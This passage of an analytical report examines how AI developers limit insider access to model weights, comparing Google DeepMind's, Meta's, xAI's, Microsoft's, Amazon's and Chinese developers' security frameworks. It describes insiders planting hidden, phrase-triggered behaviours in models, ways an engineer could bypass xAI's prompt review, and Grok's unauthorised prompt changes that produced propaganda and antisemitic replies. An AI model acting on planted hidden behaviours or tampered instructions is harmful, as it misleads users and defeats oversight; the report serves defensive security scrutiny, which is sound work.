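| Google's level in 2024 | Who could open the raw weights | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Status quo | No special limit | Multi-factor login, basic access control |
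| 1: Controlled access | Fewer people, for the most valuable models | Locked-down storage; a record of each model's origin that nobody can forge |
| 2: Lockdown of unilateral access | Nobody alone, except the core research team and people with a business need | Changes to machine learning platforms and tools |
| 3: High-trust developer environments | Developers with unilateral access, but only from special workstations | Tamper-resistant machines with enhanced logging |
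| 4: Advanced protection | Generally nobody, even with a colleague's approval | Confidential computing on Google's own chips; dedicated hardware |

The exemption at Level 2 covers the people who work most closely with the weights. Suppose 1,000 employees could each reach the weights alone, 100 of them are in the core research team, and each has the 0.1% chance of being malicious assumed earlier. The lockdown would cut the chance that at least one person able to act alone is malicious from about 63% to about 10%. If managers then granted business-need exceptions to another 200 people, the chance would rise to about 26%. Level 3 would make theft by the exempt developers harder and leave a better record, but they could still act without anyone else's agreement.

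Google DeepMind presented these as measures that "may be applied", and had not yet decided which level each capability threshold would require. It aimed to implement the framework by early 2025. The table therefore lists options and doesn't establish that Google had locked down unilateral access to any model.

### What removing unilateral access would take

A rule about opening files would leave out many of the ways to reach weights in a company where many teams train, fine-tune and serve models on shared platforms. The framework doesn't include a design for the lockdown, but a company that wanted a lockdown would have to close at least five routes to the weights.

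1. Training saves checkpoints, which are full copies of the weights so far. Storage has to refuse requests from individual accounts and release checkpoints only to approved programs.
2. A researcher who fine-tunes a model runs a program that loads the weights into memory, and the same program could write them somewhere else. Either a second person has to review the code, or the platform has to offer only fixed operations that return results without weights.
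3. An engineer who maintains a shared tool could add a few lines that copy the weights whenever another team uses it. Every change therefore needs a second engineer's approval, and the machines have to reject software that skipped this review.
4. An administrator could add their own name to the access list, so changes to permissions need a second approver too.
5. A fine-tuned or compressed copy may be almost as valuable as the original. The rule protects these copies only if the platform knows which files descend from a protected model.

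Google put the record of origin at Level 1, before the lockdown, because of the last route. For this record it chose Build Level 3 of SLSA, an industry standard for recording how software was made. At that level the build system produces the record itself, so the person who starts a build can't forge it. For models, this record would let a storage system recognise a descendant of Gemini even if someone had renamed it, and would help expose an insider who swapped in an altered model.

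The second route takes the most work to close. If 300 researchers each ran ten new versions of their code a day and a colleague spent five minutes reviewing each version, the reviews would take 250 hours of work a day. That may be why Google proposed to exempt its core research team, though it didn't give a reason. Fixed operations would avoid most of this reviewing, but they suit serving a finished model much better than research.

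### How the levels changed

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) replaced this scale with RAND's and assigned a level to each capability threshold for misuse. The table gives the levels in all four versions.

| Model capability | 1.0, May 2024 | 2.0, Feb 2025 | 3.0, Sept 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps with biological weapons (from 2.0, also chemical, radiological and nuclear) | None assigned | SL2 | SL2 | SL2+ |
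| Helps with serious cyberattacks | None assigned | SL2 | SL2 | SL2+ |
| Manipulates people's beliefs on a large scale | No threshold | No threshold | SL2 | SL2+ |
| Substantially speeds up AI research | None assigned | SL3 | SL3 | SL3 |
| Automates AI research | None assigned | SL4 | SL4 | SL4 |
| Wording on one person's access | Lockdown, with exemptions | None | Example at SL3 | Example at SL3 |

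Version 1.0 also had a threshold for models that could acquire resources and run copies of themselves. Google removed it in version 2.0, saying that SL2 would be adequate against misuse of such a model and that its new section on misaligned AI covered most of the remaining danger.

The lockdown disappeared when Google DeepMind moved to RAND's scale, because it adopted only RAND's security goals and principles. It excluded RAND's benchmarks, the concrete measures for each level, quoting RAND's warning that they are not a complete standard. That is a fair reading of RAND, but the benchmarks include the caps on how many people have access and the rules on second approvers. When Google recommends SL3, it is therefore committing to resist the kind of attacker RAND describes, including a disgruntled employee, but not to any particular limit on the number of staff with access.

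Google had rated its Level 1, the first step above the status quo on its earlier scale, as roughly equal to RAND's third level, and the lockdown as between the third and fourth. On that comparison, the SL2 it recommended in 2025 for models that could help cause mass casualties was weaker than Level 1. Version 1.0 had assigned no level to those models, so the recommendation did not break a promise. The comparison is rough because version 1.0 cited an earlier RAND working paper.

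Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) mentions unilateral access again. According to a footnote, SL3 "may include" measures to prevent unilateral access, harden infrastructure and stop data from leaving. Unlike the 2024 table, the footnote doesn't exempt a core research team, so on paper it goes further. But Google gave this only as an example, without a definition or a list of measures, and only for models that have already substantially accelerated AI progress. SL4 builds on SL3, so the example also covers models that automate AI research. It doesn't cover models that could help someone build a biological weapon.

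### What SL2+ adds for insiders

The April 2026 revision of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* was the first to name insider threats as a reason for a security level. It defines SL2+ as RAND's SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. This partly addresses the omission of insiders from RAND's SL2. Google also had its own case to consider, since a former engineer had stolen AI trade secrets from it.

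Google's examples of the extra measures include dedicated insider-risk teams, background and identity checks for staff with sensitive access, and reviews of training data for signs of tampering. Google would also simulate attacks by well-resourced groups and keep staff available around the clock to respond to incidents. These measures could deter or catch a malicious employee, but none of them stops a lone employee with valid access from copying the weights. Google still lists preventing that as an example at SL3.

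Google DeepMind raised the security level for models that could help with biological and similar weapons, but its main reason for keeping that level relatively low hasn't changed. It argues that the people who would gain most from such a model have few resources and probably couldn't steal it. Like Anthropic's explanation for excluding insiders with access, this argument doesn't account for an employee who publishes the weights.

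Version 3.1 also widened the purpose of the security measures beyond preventing theft to include preventing unauthorised changes to the weights. This covers an insider who plants a hidden behaviour in a model without copying it. Google added lower thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, for models that could cause significant but not severe harm. It recommends no numbered security level for these and asks only that security be adequate.

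According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, the revision was the only version of the framework that Google published without a press release.

### Why Google ties its security to other developers

Google DeepMind recommends each security level for the whole industry, but allows itself to use a lower one if it judges its security adequate, for example because its security matches that of other models with similar capabilities. If two developers both made this comparison, each could cite the other's weak controls as a reason not to improve its own. Google DeepMind can also set a recommendation aside if it decides that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

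Google was firmer in 2024, when it wrote that it would pause further development or deployment, or add protocols such as more precise tests, if a model approached a threshold before the right protections were ready. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that its response "may involve" a pause. From version 3.0, it listed conditions under which further development is acceptable, including the adequacy judgement. Version 2.0 also named three internal councils that could approve the response when a model neared a threshold. Version 3.1 refers only to the "appropriate governance function", so outsiders can't tell who would approve a lower level of security.

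Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) explains the link to other companies by calling security a "collective-action problem". One company's protections do much less for society if thieves can get an equally dangerous model elsewhere. If Google and three other developers had equivalent models, each with an independent 10% chance of leaking in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 34%. Cutting Google's risk alone to 1% would lower that to only about 28%, while cutting all four developers' risks to 1% would lower it to about 4%.

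The argument is sound if a thief would be satisfied with any developer's model. It fails when Google is the first to reach a capability, because then the whole risk of a leak comes from Google. It also has little to do with an insider who tampers with Gemini, since that harms Gemini's users however well other developers protect their models.

Google has softened the condition over time. Version 2.0 said that Google's adoption of the protocols "may depend" on whether others adopted similar ones. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 drop that sentence but keep the claim that the measures work only if everyone takes them. The condition remains for SL4, which Google still says the field as a whole must adopt.

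### What Google describes as current practice

Google DeepMind says it currently uses Google's Secure AI Framework, a general approach to securing AI systems, and the security infrastructure shared across the company. The framework has six elements, including detection and response, automated defences and consistent controls across platforms. Google tests its infrastructure with simulated attacks and improves it based on the results. Its baseline controls include background checks and access restrictions.

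These statements are more than plans, but they are general. The controls that apply across platforms could include a rule that two people must approve access to weights, and the company-wide infrastructure could enforce such a rule. The Frontier Safety Framework doesn't say which rules from these wider systems apply to Gemini's weights, how many people can access them, or whether that access expires. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published at least an outline of the steps an employee must follow to get access.

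Google may well secure its models more tightly than it recommends. In its September announcement, Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that it applies security measures as part of normal development, before models reach the thresholds. The framework also states that Google's security may commonly exceed the recommended levels. Neither statement identifies a measure that outsiders could check.

Google's reports on individual models suggest that the recommendation on unilateral access hasn't yet applied to any of them. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro reached no critical threshold. The model crossed the alert threshold for cyberattacks, an earlier warning line, and Google responded by testing more often and speeding up work on safeguards. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports the same pattern in cybersecurity.

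Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), which covers its most powerful model, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". If that is correct, Argon had not reached the threshold at which Google recommends SL3. If it had reached the cyber threshold, Google would have recommended SL2+, and Google's examples for that level do not include a second approver.

### Staff use of internal models

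Google wrote more about staff use of models in 2024 than it does now. Version 1.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework had four deployment levels. At the second-highest, Google DeepMind proposed some protection against "inappropriate internal access" to a dangerous capability, such as automatic monitoring and logging of large internal deployments, along with locking down unilateral access. At the highest, it proposed highly restricted and monitored internal use. In version 2.0, Google replaced these levels with a general process for reviewing safeguards and dropped the proposals.

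Version 3.0 covered internal use again, but mainly because of what a model might do. Google would need an approved safety case, a structured argument that the risk was acceptable, before large-scale internal use of a model that had reached an AI research threshold. Version 3.1 applies this requirement to "high-risk" internal uses of any scale, such as building security infrastructure or automating AI research. That is an improvement, because a small team with access to security systems can do a great deal of damage.

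Google wrote in version 3.1 that baseline controls, such as background checks and access restrictions, "effectively" address the risk of human insiders misusing models that cross its weapons, cyber and manipulation thresholds. It published no evidence for this judgement. Google requires further safeguards for those models, such as monitoring and jailbreak detection, only when it releases them outside the company. These safeguards are therefore not mandatory for an unreleased model, even though an engineer could try to use one to break into another company's network.

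The framework doesn't describe who may use an unreleased Gemini model, whether staff versions have the same refusals as public ones, or whether anyone reviews what employees ask. Google defines internal deployment as release to "Google employees", so it is unclear whether contractors are included. Its formal assessment of dangerous capabilities is due only before a model's first external release, so staff could be using a model before that assessment is complete.

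Google has been much more open about which outsiders can use its strongest model. When it launched Argon on 30 September, it limited access to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts to prevent misuse by hackers (Arab News, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*). It also gave the US government early access.

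## What have Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon said?

Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon published their first safety frameworks between 3 and 10 February 2025, as the deadline they had accepted at Seoul arrived. None has published a rule requiring a second person to approve access to model weights. xAI has come closest. After someone changed the instructions of its chatbot, Grok, without permission, it made a promise that covers those instructions but not the weights.

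### Meta: from "a core research team" to "heightened access controls"

Meta's first framework came closer than its later one to limiting who could access a dangerous model. Under it, Meta would restrict access to "a core research team" if it rated a model high risk, and would stop development and limit access to a small number of experts if it rated the model critical. Techzine, a technology news site, reported the rule for high-risk models as a limit on internal access. At the time, Meta released the weights of its main models, Llama, for anyone to download, so the limits would have mattered mainly for a model it decided to hold back.

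In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark without releasing the weights, which *Life After Llama* described as a pivot away from its open-weights strategy. The day before the launch, Meta replaced its earlier framework with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, under which a high-risk model gets "heightened access controls to model weights". That phrase could cover anything from a stricter login to a short list of approved people. The change log describes the new risk thresholds in some detail but doesn't mention that the reference to a core research team was removed.

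Meta also applies heightened controls to critical models, but only "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". That condition doesn't apply to high-risk models, so on paper Meta has more room to relax security for the models it considers most dangerous. The 2025 framework had the same condition but paired it with a halt to development. Meta may now continue developing a critical model if it judges the catastrophic risks acceptable.

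Meta wrote that strictly narrowing access to weights is "functionally incompatible with continued active development", because more of the team needs to work with the model during development. Some of RAND's experts raised a similar objection to limiting access to a few dozen people.

The rule for high-risk models applied almost at once. In Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, the company rated Muse Spark high risk for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards. Meta bases its security measures on that rating, so Muse Spark's weights should already have had the heightened controls. The same report has a short section on weight security, written as a description of current practice:

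- Meta keeps a central inventory of model weights, tracks where they are throughout a model's life, and has a process for finding copies that nobody registered.
- Each checkpoint gets a sensitivity score, and higher scores bring stricter controls.
- Controls on reading and writing limit access to the weights.
- A central team watches continuously for unauthorised access, tampering or theft, and can investigate and contain an incident.

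The inventory matters because it can turn up forgotten copies that other controls miss. Limits on write access also make it harder for an insider to alter a model. But Meta doesn't explain what any score requires, how many people can read the weights, whether their access expires or whether a colleague has to approve it. "Access to model weights is limited" would be true whether 20 people had access or 2,000. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, from July, also has a section on weight security.

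Meta does not name an insider-risk programme in either the framework or the April report. But in the framework it promises a baseline of controls against "internal and external threat actors", which includes insiders without an exclusion like Anthropic's. Meta also pledged an insider threat detection programme in the 2023 White House commitments.

Meta promises to regularly assess the catastrophic risk from its staff's use of internal models and to give "relevant authorities" a summary "as appropriate", which closely matches what SB 53 requires. It expects to need systems that analyse how staff use these models, but lists them under emerging work.

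To test Muse Spark's safety, Meta made a "helpful-only" version without the training that teaches the model to refuse. Anyone with access to that version needs no jailbreak, and Meta doesn't disclose who has it. Meta also left malicious fine-tuning out of its assessment because it assumed users wouldn't have access to the weights, which doesn't hold for an insider who can copy them. Its final rating of "moderate or lower" risk therefore applies to the public product, and an employee with the weights could do more.

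In its model card for Muse Wonder, released on 12 October 2026, Meta could not rule out high chemical and biological risk before safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026). Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) refers to a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", a new name, and promises a full safety report. Under the April framework, that report would have to include an overview of how Meta protects the weights from internal threats.

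### xAI: security standards without an approval rule

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has published four versions of its framework in under 17 months. The first, xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025), applied only to future models "not currently in development", which excluded Grok 3, launched a week later. xAI planned an update within three months and took more than six, publishing a new version on 20 August 2025. The third is dated 31 December 2025, the day before SB 53 took effect.

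SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026. The newest framework, from xAI (2026), took effect on 30 June and is still in the name of xAI LLC. Its security section doesn't mention SpaceX, so it is unclear whether SpaceX staff can access Grok's weights or would count as insiders if they did. In 2025, xAI sued a departing engineer over alleged theft of trade secrets.

xAI names insider threats among the attackers in its "Security Goal", a term from the EU code. It promises to maintain this goal and review it at least once a year. Naming an attacker is weaker than claiming to withstand one, and xAI doesn't set out what an insider would have to defeat.

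According to its framework, xAI currently encrypts the weights, grants access by role and monitors in real time to prevent unauthorised transfers. RAND calls for role-based access at SL1, its lowest security level, but encryption and monitoring go further. The framework also mentions least privilege and regular access reviews in a passage about protecting personal data and user content, and xAI may apply them to weights too. It doesn't mention a second approver, the number of people with access or an expiry on access.

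xAI bases its security on two general standards. NIST 800-171 is the US government's standard for contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified information. A SOC 2 Type II report is an independent accountant's opinion on whether the controls a company chose worked over a period of months. Both cover access control, but a company can meet either while letting one authorised engineer open the weights alone. xAI also doesn't specify whether the SOC 2 work covered its research systems or only the services it sells.

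### How insiders changed Grok's instructions

The best-documented insider incidents at any of the four companies involved Grok's system prompt, not its weights.

On 23 February 2025, days after xAI launched Grok 3, users found a line in its prompt telling it to ignore sources that said Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder who then led engineering, said on X that an employee had made the change believing it would help and had not asked anyone at the company to confirm it. He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't yet absorbed xAI's culture, and that Musk had played no part. xAI removed the line after users pointed it out.

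Babuschkin argued that the system had worked because xAI deliberately left Grok's prompts visible to users, who caught the problem. He had a point, since many companies hide their prompts and an outsider might never have found the line. But users could act only after the altered prompt was live, and his account confirmed that one employee could change what Grok told the public without anyone else's agreement.

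At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone altered the prompt of the Grok account that answers users on X. Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects, including a question about a baseball player's pay. The next day, xAI said an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, in violation of company policy.

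xAI also disclosed that it already had a review process for prompt changes and that someone had circumvented it. It announced three measures:

1. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, so that anyone could read and comment on each change.
2. It would add checks so that employees "can't modify the prompt without review".
3. A team would watch Grok's answers around the clock and respond to problems that automated systems missed.

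The review rule is a form of multi-party authorisation, but xAI didn't explain how it would work, name the person responsible, or say how they had got past the existing review. An engineer might get past a review by editing the live settings directly, using a permission meant for emergencies, or approving their own change from another account. A stricter rule for the review page would stop none of these. As with approvals for weights, the software itself has to enforce the rule, including for administrators. It is also unclear whether the rule binds Musk, who controls the company.

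Publishing the prompts lets outsiders compare Grok's behaviour with the text on GitHub, but they can't confirm that the live system uses that text and nothing else.

That weakness showed within two months, when an update to the code that feeds the Grok account on X brought back a set of old instructions late on 7 July 2025. For about 16 hours Grok echoed extremist posts from users, praised Adolf Hitler and produced antisemitic replies. xAI apologised and blamed the code update, which it did not describe as unauthorised. Even if the new rule on prompt changes was in force and everyone followed it, a change elsewhere in the software could still alter Grok's instructions, so approval has to cover the code that assembles the prompt as well as the prompt.

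xAI now lists system prompts among its safeguards against misuse, since they carry its basic refusal policy. An employee who can rewrite the prompt can therefore weaken a safety control. The 2026 framework nevertheless has no rule on who may change the prompt, and it doesn't repeat the promise of May 2025. It does list "public comments from the X platform" as a way to learn of incidents, which is how the world learned of both unauthorised changes.

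### Microsoft: a limit by team, for high-risk models

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) is the most specific of the four on who should have access. Microsoft rates models from low to critical risk in three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and advanced autonomy. For a model rated high in any area, it calls for security that can withstand most cybercrime groups and insider threats. Its examples of such security include limiting access to the most capable models' weights to core research, safety and security teams.

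This is close to what Meta had written five days earlier and later dropped. It also resembles the exemption in Google DeepMind's abandoned lockdown, but Microsoft restricts access to the core team, while Google would have let that team keep opening weights alone. Microsoft doesn't say how large the teams are, so the rule doesn't cap the number of people who can reach the weights, and its examples don't include a second approver.

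Microsoft also asks for simulated attacks on high-risk models, by outside testers where appropriate. For critical models, it expects to need locked-down workstations with extra logging, and physical limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold weights. It says security practice isn't yet mature enough for such models, so these measures are plans. The measures for high-risk models are also examples of what Microsoft would require after a model reaches that rating.

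Microsoft's 2023 answer to the UK government is more useful on current practice, though general. It described identity and access controls, encryption of weights, and monitoring for internal as well as external threats. An outsider can tell from this that Microsoft had some defence against insiders that year, as it had pledged to the White House, but not how it worked.

### Amazon: permission groups and hardware keys

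By contrast, Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2025) makes only brief promises about future models, but an appendix describes how the company already secures model development on its own cloud service, Amazon Web Services.

Amazon says engineers and data scientists who work on model systems or data must belong to the right "Critical Permission Groups" and log in with a hardware security key from a computer that Amazon manages. The key would stop an attacker with a stolen password, and the group requirement would stop an employee from another department, but neither would stop a malicious group member. Amazon doesn't disclose who admits people to a group, how many members the groups have or whether membership expires. It describes no separate approval each time a member opens the weights, so membership appears to give standing access.

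Amazon also allows temporary local copies of model data for experiments if they stay encrypted on managed computers. "Model data" may not include full weights. If it does, the practice falls short of RAND's SL2, under which weights stay on servers.

Amazon's framework relies heavily on the Nitro system, the server design that keeps the company's cloud staff out of customers' data. Nitro provides much less protection against a researcher on the model team, because it is meant to give that person access.

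### Staff use of unreleased models

None of the four frameworks limits which employees may use an unreleased model or requires anyone to review what they ask it. Amazon's central promise is not to deploy a model that crosses its danger thresholds without safeguards, which doesn't cover what its staff may do with the model before deployment. xAI will develop, release or use a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, but this condition sets no rules for the people using the model.

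According to Nolan, the reported rules for the US government's voluntary review process would limit employees' access to a new model during a 30-day review and keep it in a high-security environment with detailed access logs. That would be stricter than anything the four companies have published about their own staff's access, though the limit would presumably end with the review.

### Why have they disclosed so little?

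Open-weight releases explain some of Meta's silence. A company that plans to give its weights away has less reason to describe who guards them, and Meta published its first detailed account of weight security with its first closed Muse model. This explanation has since weakened. In August 2026 Meta released a small open model, Muse Glimmer, and promised to open the weights of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). An early September update reproduced in Releasebot's *Meta AI Updates & Release Notes* (2026) still listed a Muse Spark open-weights release as a future step. Meta launched Muse Wonder, the strongest model, only through its own services.

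Open weights also need protection before release. If an insider plants a hidden behaviour in a model before Meta publishes it, everyone who downloads the model gets the altered version, and Meta can't recall the copies. The explanation doesn't apply to Amazon, which offers its Nova models only as a service, or to xAI's current models, because xAI has released the weights of only older versions of Grok.

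Amazon and Microsoft more likely consider the subject already covered. Both sell cloud services to banks and governments, and both hold long lists of security certifications. Amazon's appendix reads like a summary of its cloud security with a few sentences about models added. Certifications can show that a company manages access in an orderly way, but not how many people can open a particular model, because an auditor checks whether the company follows its own access policy, and that policy can allow broad access. OpenAI trained its models on Microsoft's cloud and still published an outline of its approval process, so a well-certified cloud doesn't make such an outline unnecessary.

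Their late start could explain why Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon disclosed less at first. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, 17 months before they did, and took another 20 months to describe its approval procedure as current practice. The four companies' frameworks were also 20 months old by October 2026, so if they were following the same path later, they should have published something comparable by then. Meta had disclosed more about inventory and monitoring but less about who has access. xAI had added named standards and attackers but nothing about approval, so the missing details don't seem to appear with time alone.

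The remaining explanation is unwillingness, which outsiders can't observe directly, but the timing of the disclosures suggests it. All four frameworks appeared in the week of a summit deadline. xAI issued a new version the day before California's law took effect, adopted the EU code's vocabulary after signing its safety chapter, and published Grok's prompts the day after a public embarrassment. Meta's promise to report on internal use matches what California requires. At Meta and xAI, the founders control the company and could order more openness at any time.

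These companies seem to publish what a deadline, law or scandal forces them to, and no such pressure has yet made them disclose how many people can access weights or what approval that access requires. Some may have no approval rule to disclose. Outsiders cannot distinguish a company that keeps a strict two-person rule secret from one that has no such rule, so the gaps below are not good evidence of strong hidden controls.

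| Question | Meta | xAI | Microsoft | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may reach unreleased weights? | "Limited" access; the 2025 wording about a core research team has gone | People whose role allows it | For high-risk models, core research, safety and security teams | Members of permission groups with hardware keys |
| Must a second person approve? | No published rule | No published rule for weights; promised for Grok's prompt in May 2025 | No published rule | No published rule |
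| Is there an insider-risk programme? | Pledged in 2023; central monitoring for theft and tampering | Insiders named in its Security Goal; no programme described | Pledged in 2023; monitoring for internal threats | Pledged in 2023; no programme described in the framework |
| Do limits apply to staff use of internal models? | Risk assessments and reports to authorities; no published limit on users | No published limit on users | No published limit on users | No published limit on users |
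| Pledge, plan or practice? | Inventory and monitoring are practice; heightened controls are a pledge | Encryption and access by role are practice; prompt review is a pledge | Team limits are a pledge with examples; general security is practice | Mostly practice |

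## What have Chinese developers said?

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), Moonshot, MiniMax, ByteDance, Tencent and Xiaomi develop large AI models in China, and several of them publish the weights of their strongest models for anyone to download. Chinese developers have signed joint safety commitments, and in November 2026 Zhipu helped write a detailed framework on the risks of open weights. Neither the fullest text of the commitments nor the framework has a rule on which employees can open unreleased weights.

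### What the companies signed

At the May 2024 summit, Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign the Seoul commitments, which include a brief promise on insider threat safeguards. Singer (2025) reports in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the organisers had approached other Chinese companies beforehand, and thinks their absence did not necessarily show a lack of interest.

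In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments of the AI Industry Alliance, a consortium guided by China's industry ministry. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) also lists Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent as signatories. Singer counts 16 of the 17 as having made no such commitments before, which implies that the other was Zhipu. He found the wording similar to that of the Seoul commitments, and sometimes identical, but with fuller requirements on data and infrastructure security and a line on open-source releases.

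The ministry's think tank, CAICT, presented an extended version in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. Members of CnAISDA, a Chinese AI safety network, launched the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), which contains seven commitments. Companies promise to appoint someone responsible for AI security, test models before release, run regular simulated attacks on their infrastructure and disclose how they govern safety. The text doesn't mention model weights, insiders or staff use of models.

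The clause closest to insider access is about data. Companies promise to encrypt operational data and limit access to business secrets, private user information and uploaded documents to authorised use. The clause describes leaks in which an AI model reveals such data in its answers, which has little to do with an engineer copying files. A generous reading could still include the weights of an unreleased model, since the model is a valuable business secret. Companies also promise to detect data poisoning, the planting of corrupted examples in training data, which would cover poisoning by an employee.

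The omission of weights from these voluntary promises could also affect regulation. Singer notes that the alliance's recommendations in 2019 and 2020 became a foundation for Chinese regulation of recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If regulators build on the alliance's work again, they will start from a text that doesn't address who can access a model.

CAICT said it would implement the framework partly through company disclosures. A reader commenting on AI Frontiers, an online publication, claimed that DeepSeek and other large companies had already disclosed on a CAICT website in July 2025 how they carried out the original commitments. This is weak evidence, but if those disclosures exist, they are an obvious place to look for Chinese companies' descriptions of their access controls.

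### Frameworks for dangerous models

The Seoul signatories, including Zhipu, promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an American non-profit that tests frontier models, lists 12 published policies, none from a Chinese developer. The list includes the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's policy, so Zhipu was still missing more than seven months after the deadline. METR may have overlooked a document in Chinese.

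Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, have written a general framework for Chinese developers, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. They published version 1.0 in 2025 and version 2.0 in July 2026. The laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses the first version to assess AI models in seven risk areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and manipulation. Those tests measure what a model can do and don't cover which employees can copy its weights.

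According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), the internal governance section of version 2.0 concentrates on risk committees, review boards and lines of accountability. A committee can restrict access, but its existence doesn't show that it has done so.

Tse and colleagues wrote a separate framework as a companion to version 2.0. Five of the eight contributors work at Concordia AI and three at Zhipu. The framework consists mostly of recommendations to developers, so it doesn't commit Zhipu to anything, and it sets no limit on staff access to weights.

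The framework's list of threats partly explains the gap. Its "internal factors" are misaligned models and biased training data. They don't include employees, though human error appears among the operational factors. The framework also describes four types of people who might misuse a model, from ordinary users to organisations with as much expertise and computing power as a developer. All four get the model by downloading it after release.

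Under the framework, developers can publish green-zone models, should restrict or stage the release of yellow-zone models, and should suspend the release of red-zone models. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 is the example of a staged release. Vetted security partners evaluated it first in controlled settings, wider access followed, and Zhipu published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This account of what Zhipu did is stronger evidence than the framework's recommendations.

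These zones depend on insider controls that the framework doesn't describe. A red-zone model is too dangerous to publish, but its weights remain on the developer's servers. If one employee uploaded them publicly, nobody could recall the copies. Weights could leak in the same way between the stages of a staged release, which also gives outside testers early access to the model.

The table shows how much evidence there is for each company. "None found" means a search found no rule, though the company may have published one. "Not examined" means the documents have not yet been checked.

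| Company | Joint commitments | Published rule on staff access to weights or internal models |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Seoul, May 2024; apparently also December 2024 | None in the framework it helped write; investor documents not examined |
| DeepSeek | December 2024 | None found; reported CAICT disclosures not examined |
| Alibaba | December 2024 | None found; annual reports not examined |
| Tencent | December 2024 | Not examined |
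| Moonshot, MiniMax, ByteDance, Xiaomi | Not examined | Not examined |

The annual reports of Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi are relevant because publicly traded companies often describe information-security risks to investors. ByteDance has a new safety department, according to an October 2026 issue of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter. The department could work on insider risk, but it could equally work only on how models behave.

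### What open weights change

Nobody needs to steal weights that a developer has already published, so the EU code of practice requires signatories to protect a model only until they publish its weights or securely delete them. The code also exempts any model less capable than one that anyone can already download, and METR's sample *Safety Security Framework* (2025) includes a similar exemption. A strong Chinese open-weight release can therefore free Western companies from the code's security duties for their weaker closed models.

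Publishing a model's weights also makes some internal versions less sensitive. Companies with closed weights have to guard copies without safety training, such as Meta's "helpful-only" version of Muse Spark. Tse and colleagues cite research showing that a small number of harmful examples can undo a model's safety training. Anyone with the published weights and some skill can therefore make a version that doesn't refuse harmful requests, so an insider who leaks the developer's own version adds little risk.

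Before release, the weights of an open model are as sensitive as those of any closed model with the same abilities. A company that publishes four models a year and tests each for three months beforehand could have an unreleased model on its servers at all times. It may also hold larger models that it never intends to publish. Stealing a model gives the thief less of an advantage if the company plans to release it soon, unless testing leads the company to cancel the release.

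Most open-weight releases don't include the training data or the training process. A competitor can download the model but still has to work out how the developer made it, so the employees who know the method remain a target.

As with Meta's open models, an insider's tampering before release is hard to undo once the weights are public. A company that runs a model only on its own servers can replace it for everyone at once if it finds that an employee planted a hidden behaviour. An open-weight developer can publish a corrected version, but Tse and colleagues point out that nobody has to adopt it. If 10,000 businesses used the flawed model and 30% of those still using it switched each month, about 1,200 would still be running it after six months. Some would also have built new models on it.

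Tse and colleagues argue that openness helps outsiders find such problems, because independent researchers can examine the weights and compare a model's behaviour with the developer's claims. This is an advantage over closed models, but it helps less against deliberate sabotage, because a hidden behaviour may appear only after a particular phrase that the researchers don't know.

Some safeguards proposed for open models would also give insiders more power. Tse and colleagues describe filtering hazardous material out of training data as one of the most durable defences, because users can't easily restore knowledge that a model never learned. An employee who weakened the filter before training would remove that defence from every copy of the model. Another proposal is to put dangerous abilities into separate parts of a model and withhold those parts at release. Researchers have shown this only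 at small scale, but if it worked, developers would also have to guard the withheld parts.

Chinese state guidance on open models mainly concerns their users. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the second version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, by the national cybersecurity standards committee TC260, focused significantly more on open-source models than the first. According to Tse and colleagues, the guidance asks developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, warn users about risks and specify prohibited uses. None of these duties limits what a developer's own staff can do before release.

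### Passports and trade secrets

Chinese companies and authorities have reportedly restricted staff travel, which no American developer has disclosed doing. In March 2025, several outlets reported that DeepSeek employees had to hand over their passports. Asia Business Daily's *Confiscation of Employees' Passports, Ban on Overseas Travel*, relaying The Information, reported that DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had taken the passports of key employees, mainly in research and development.

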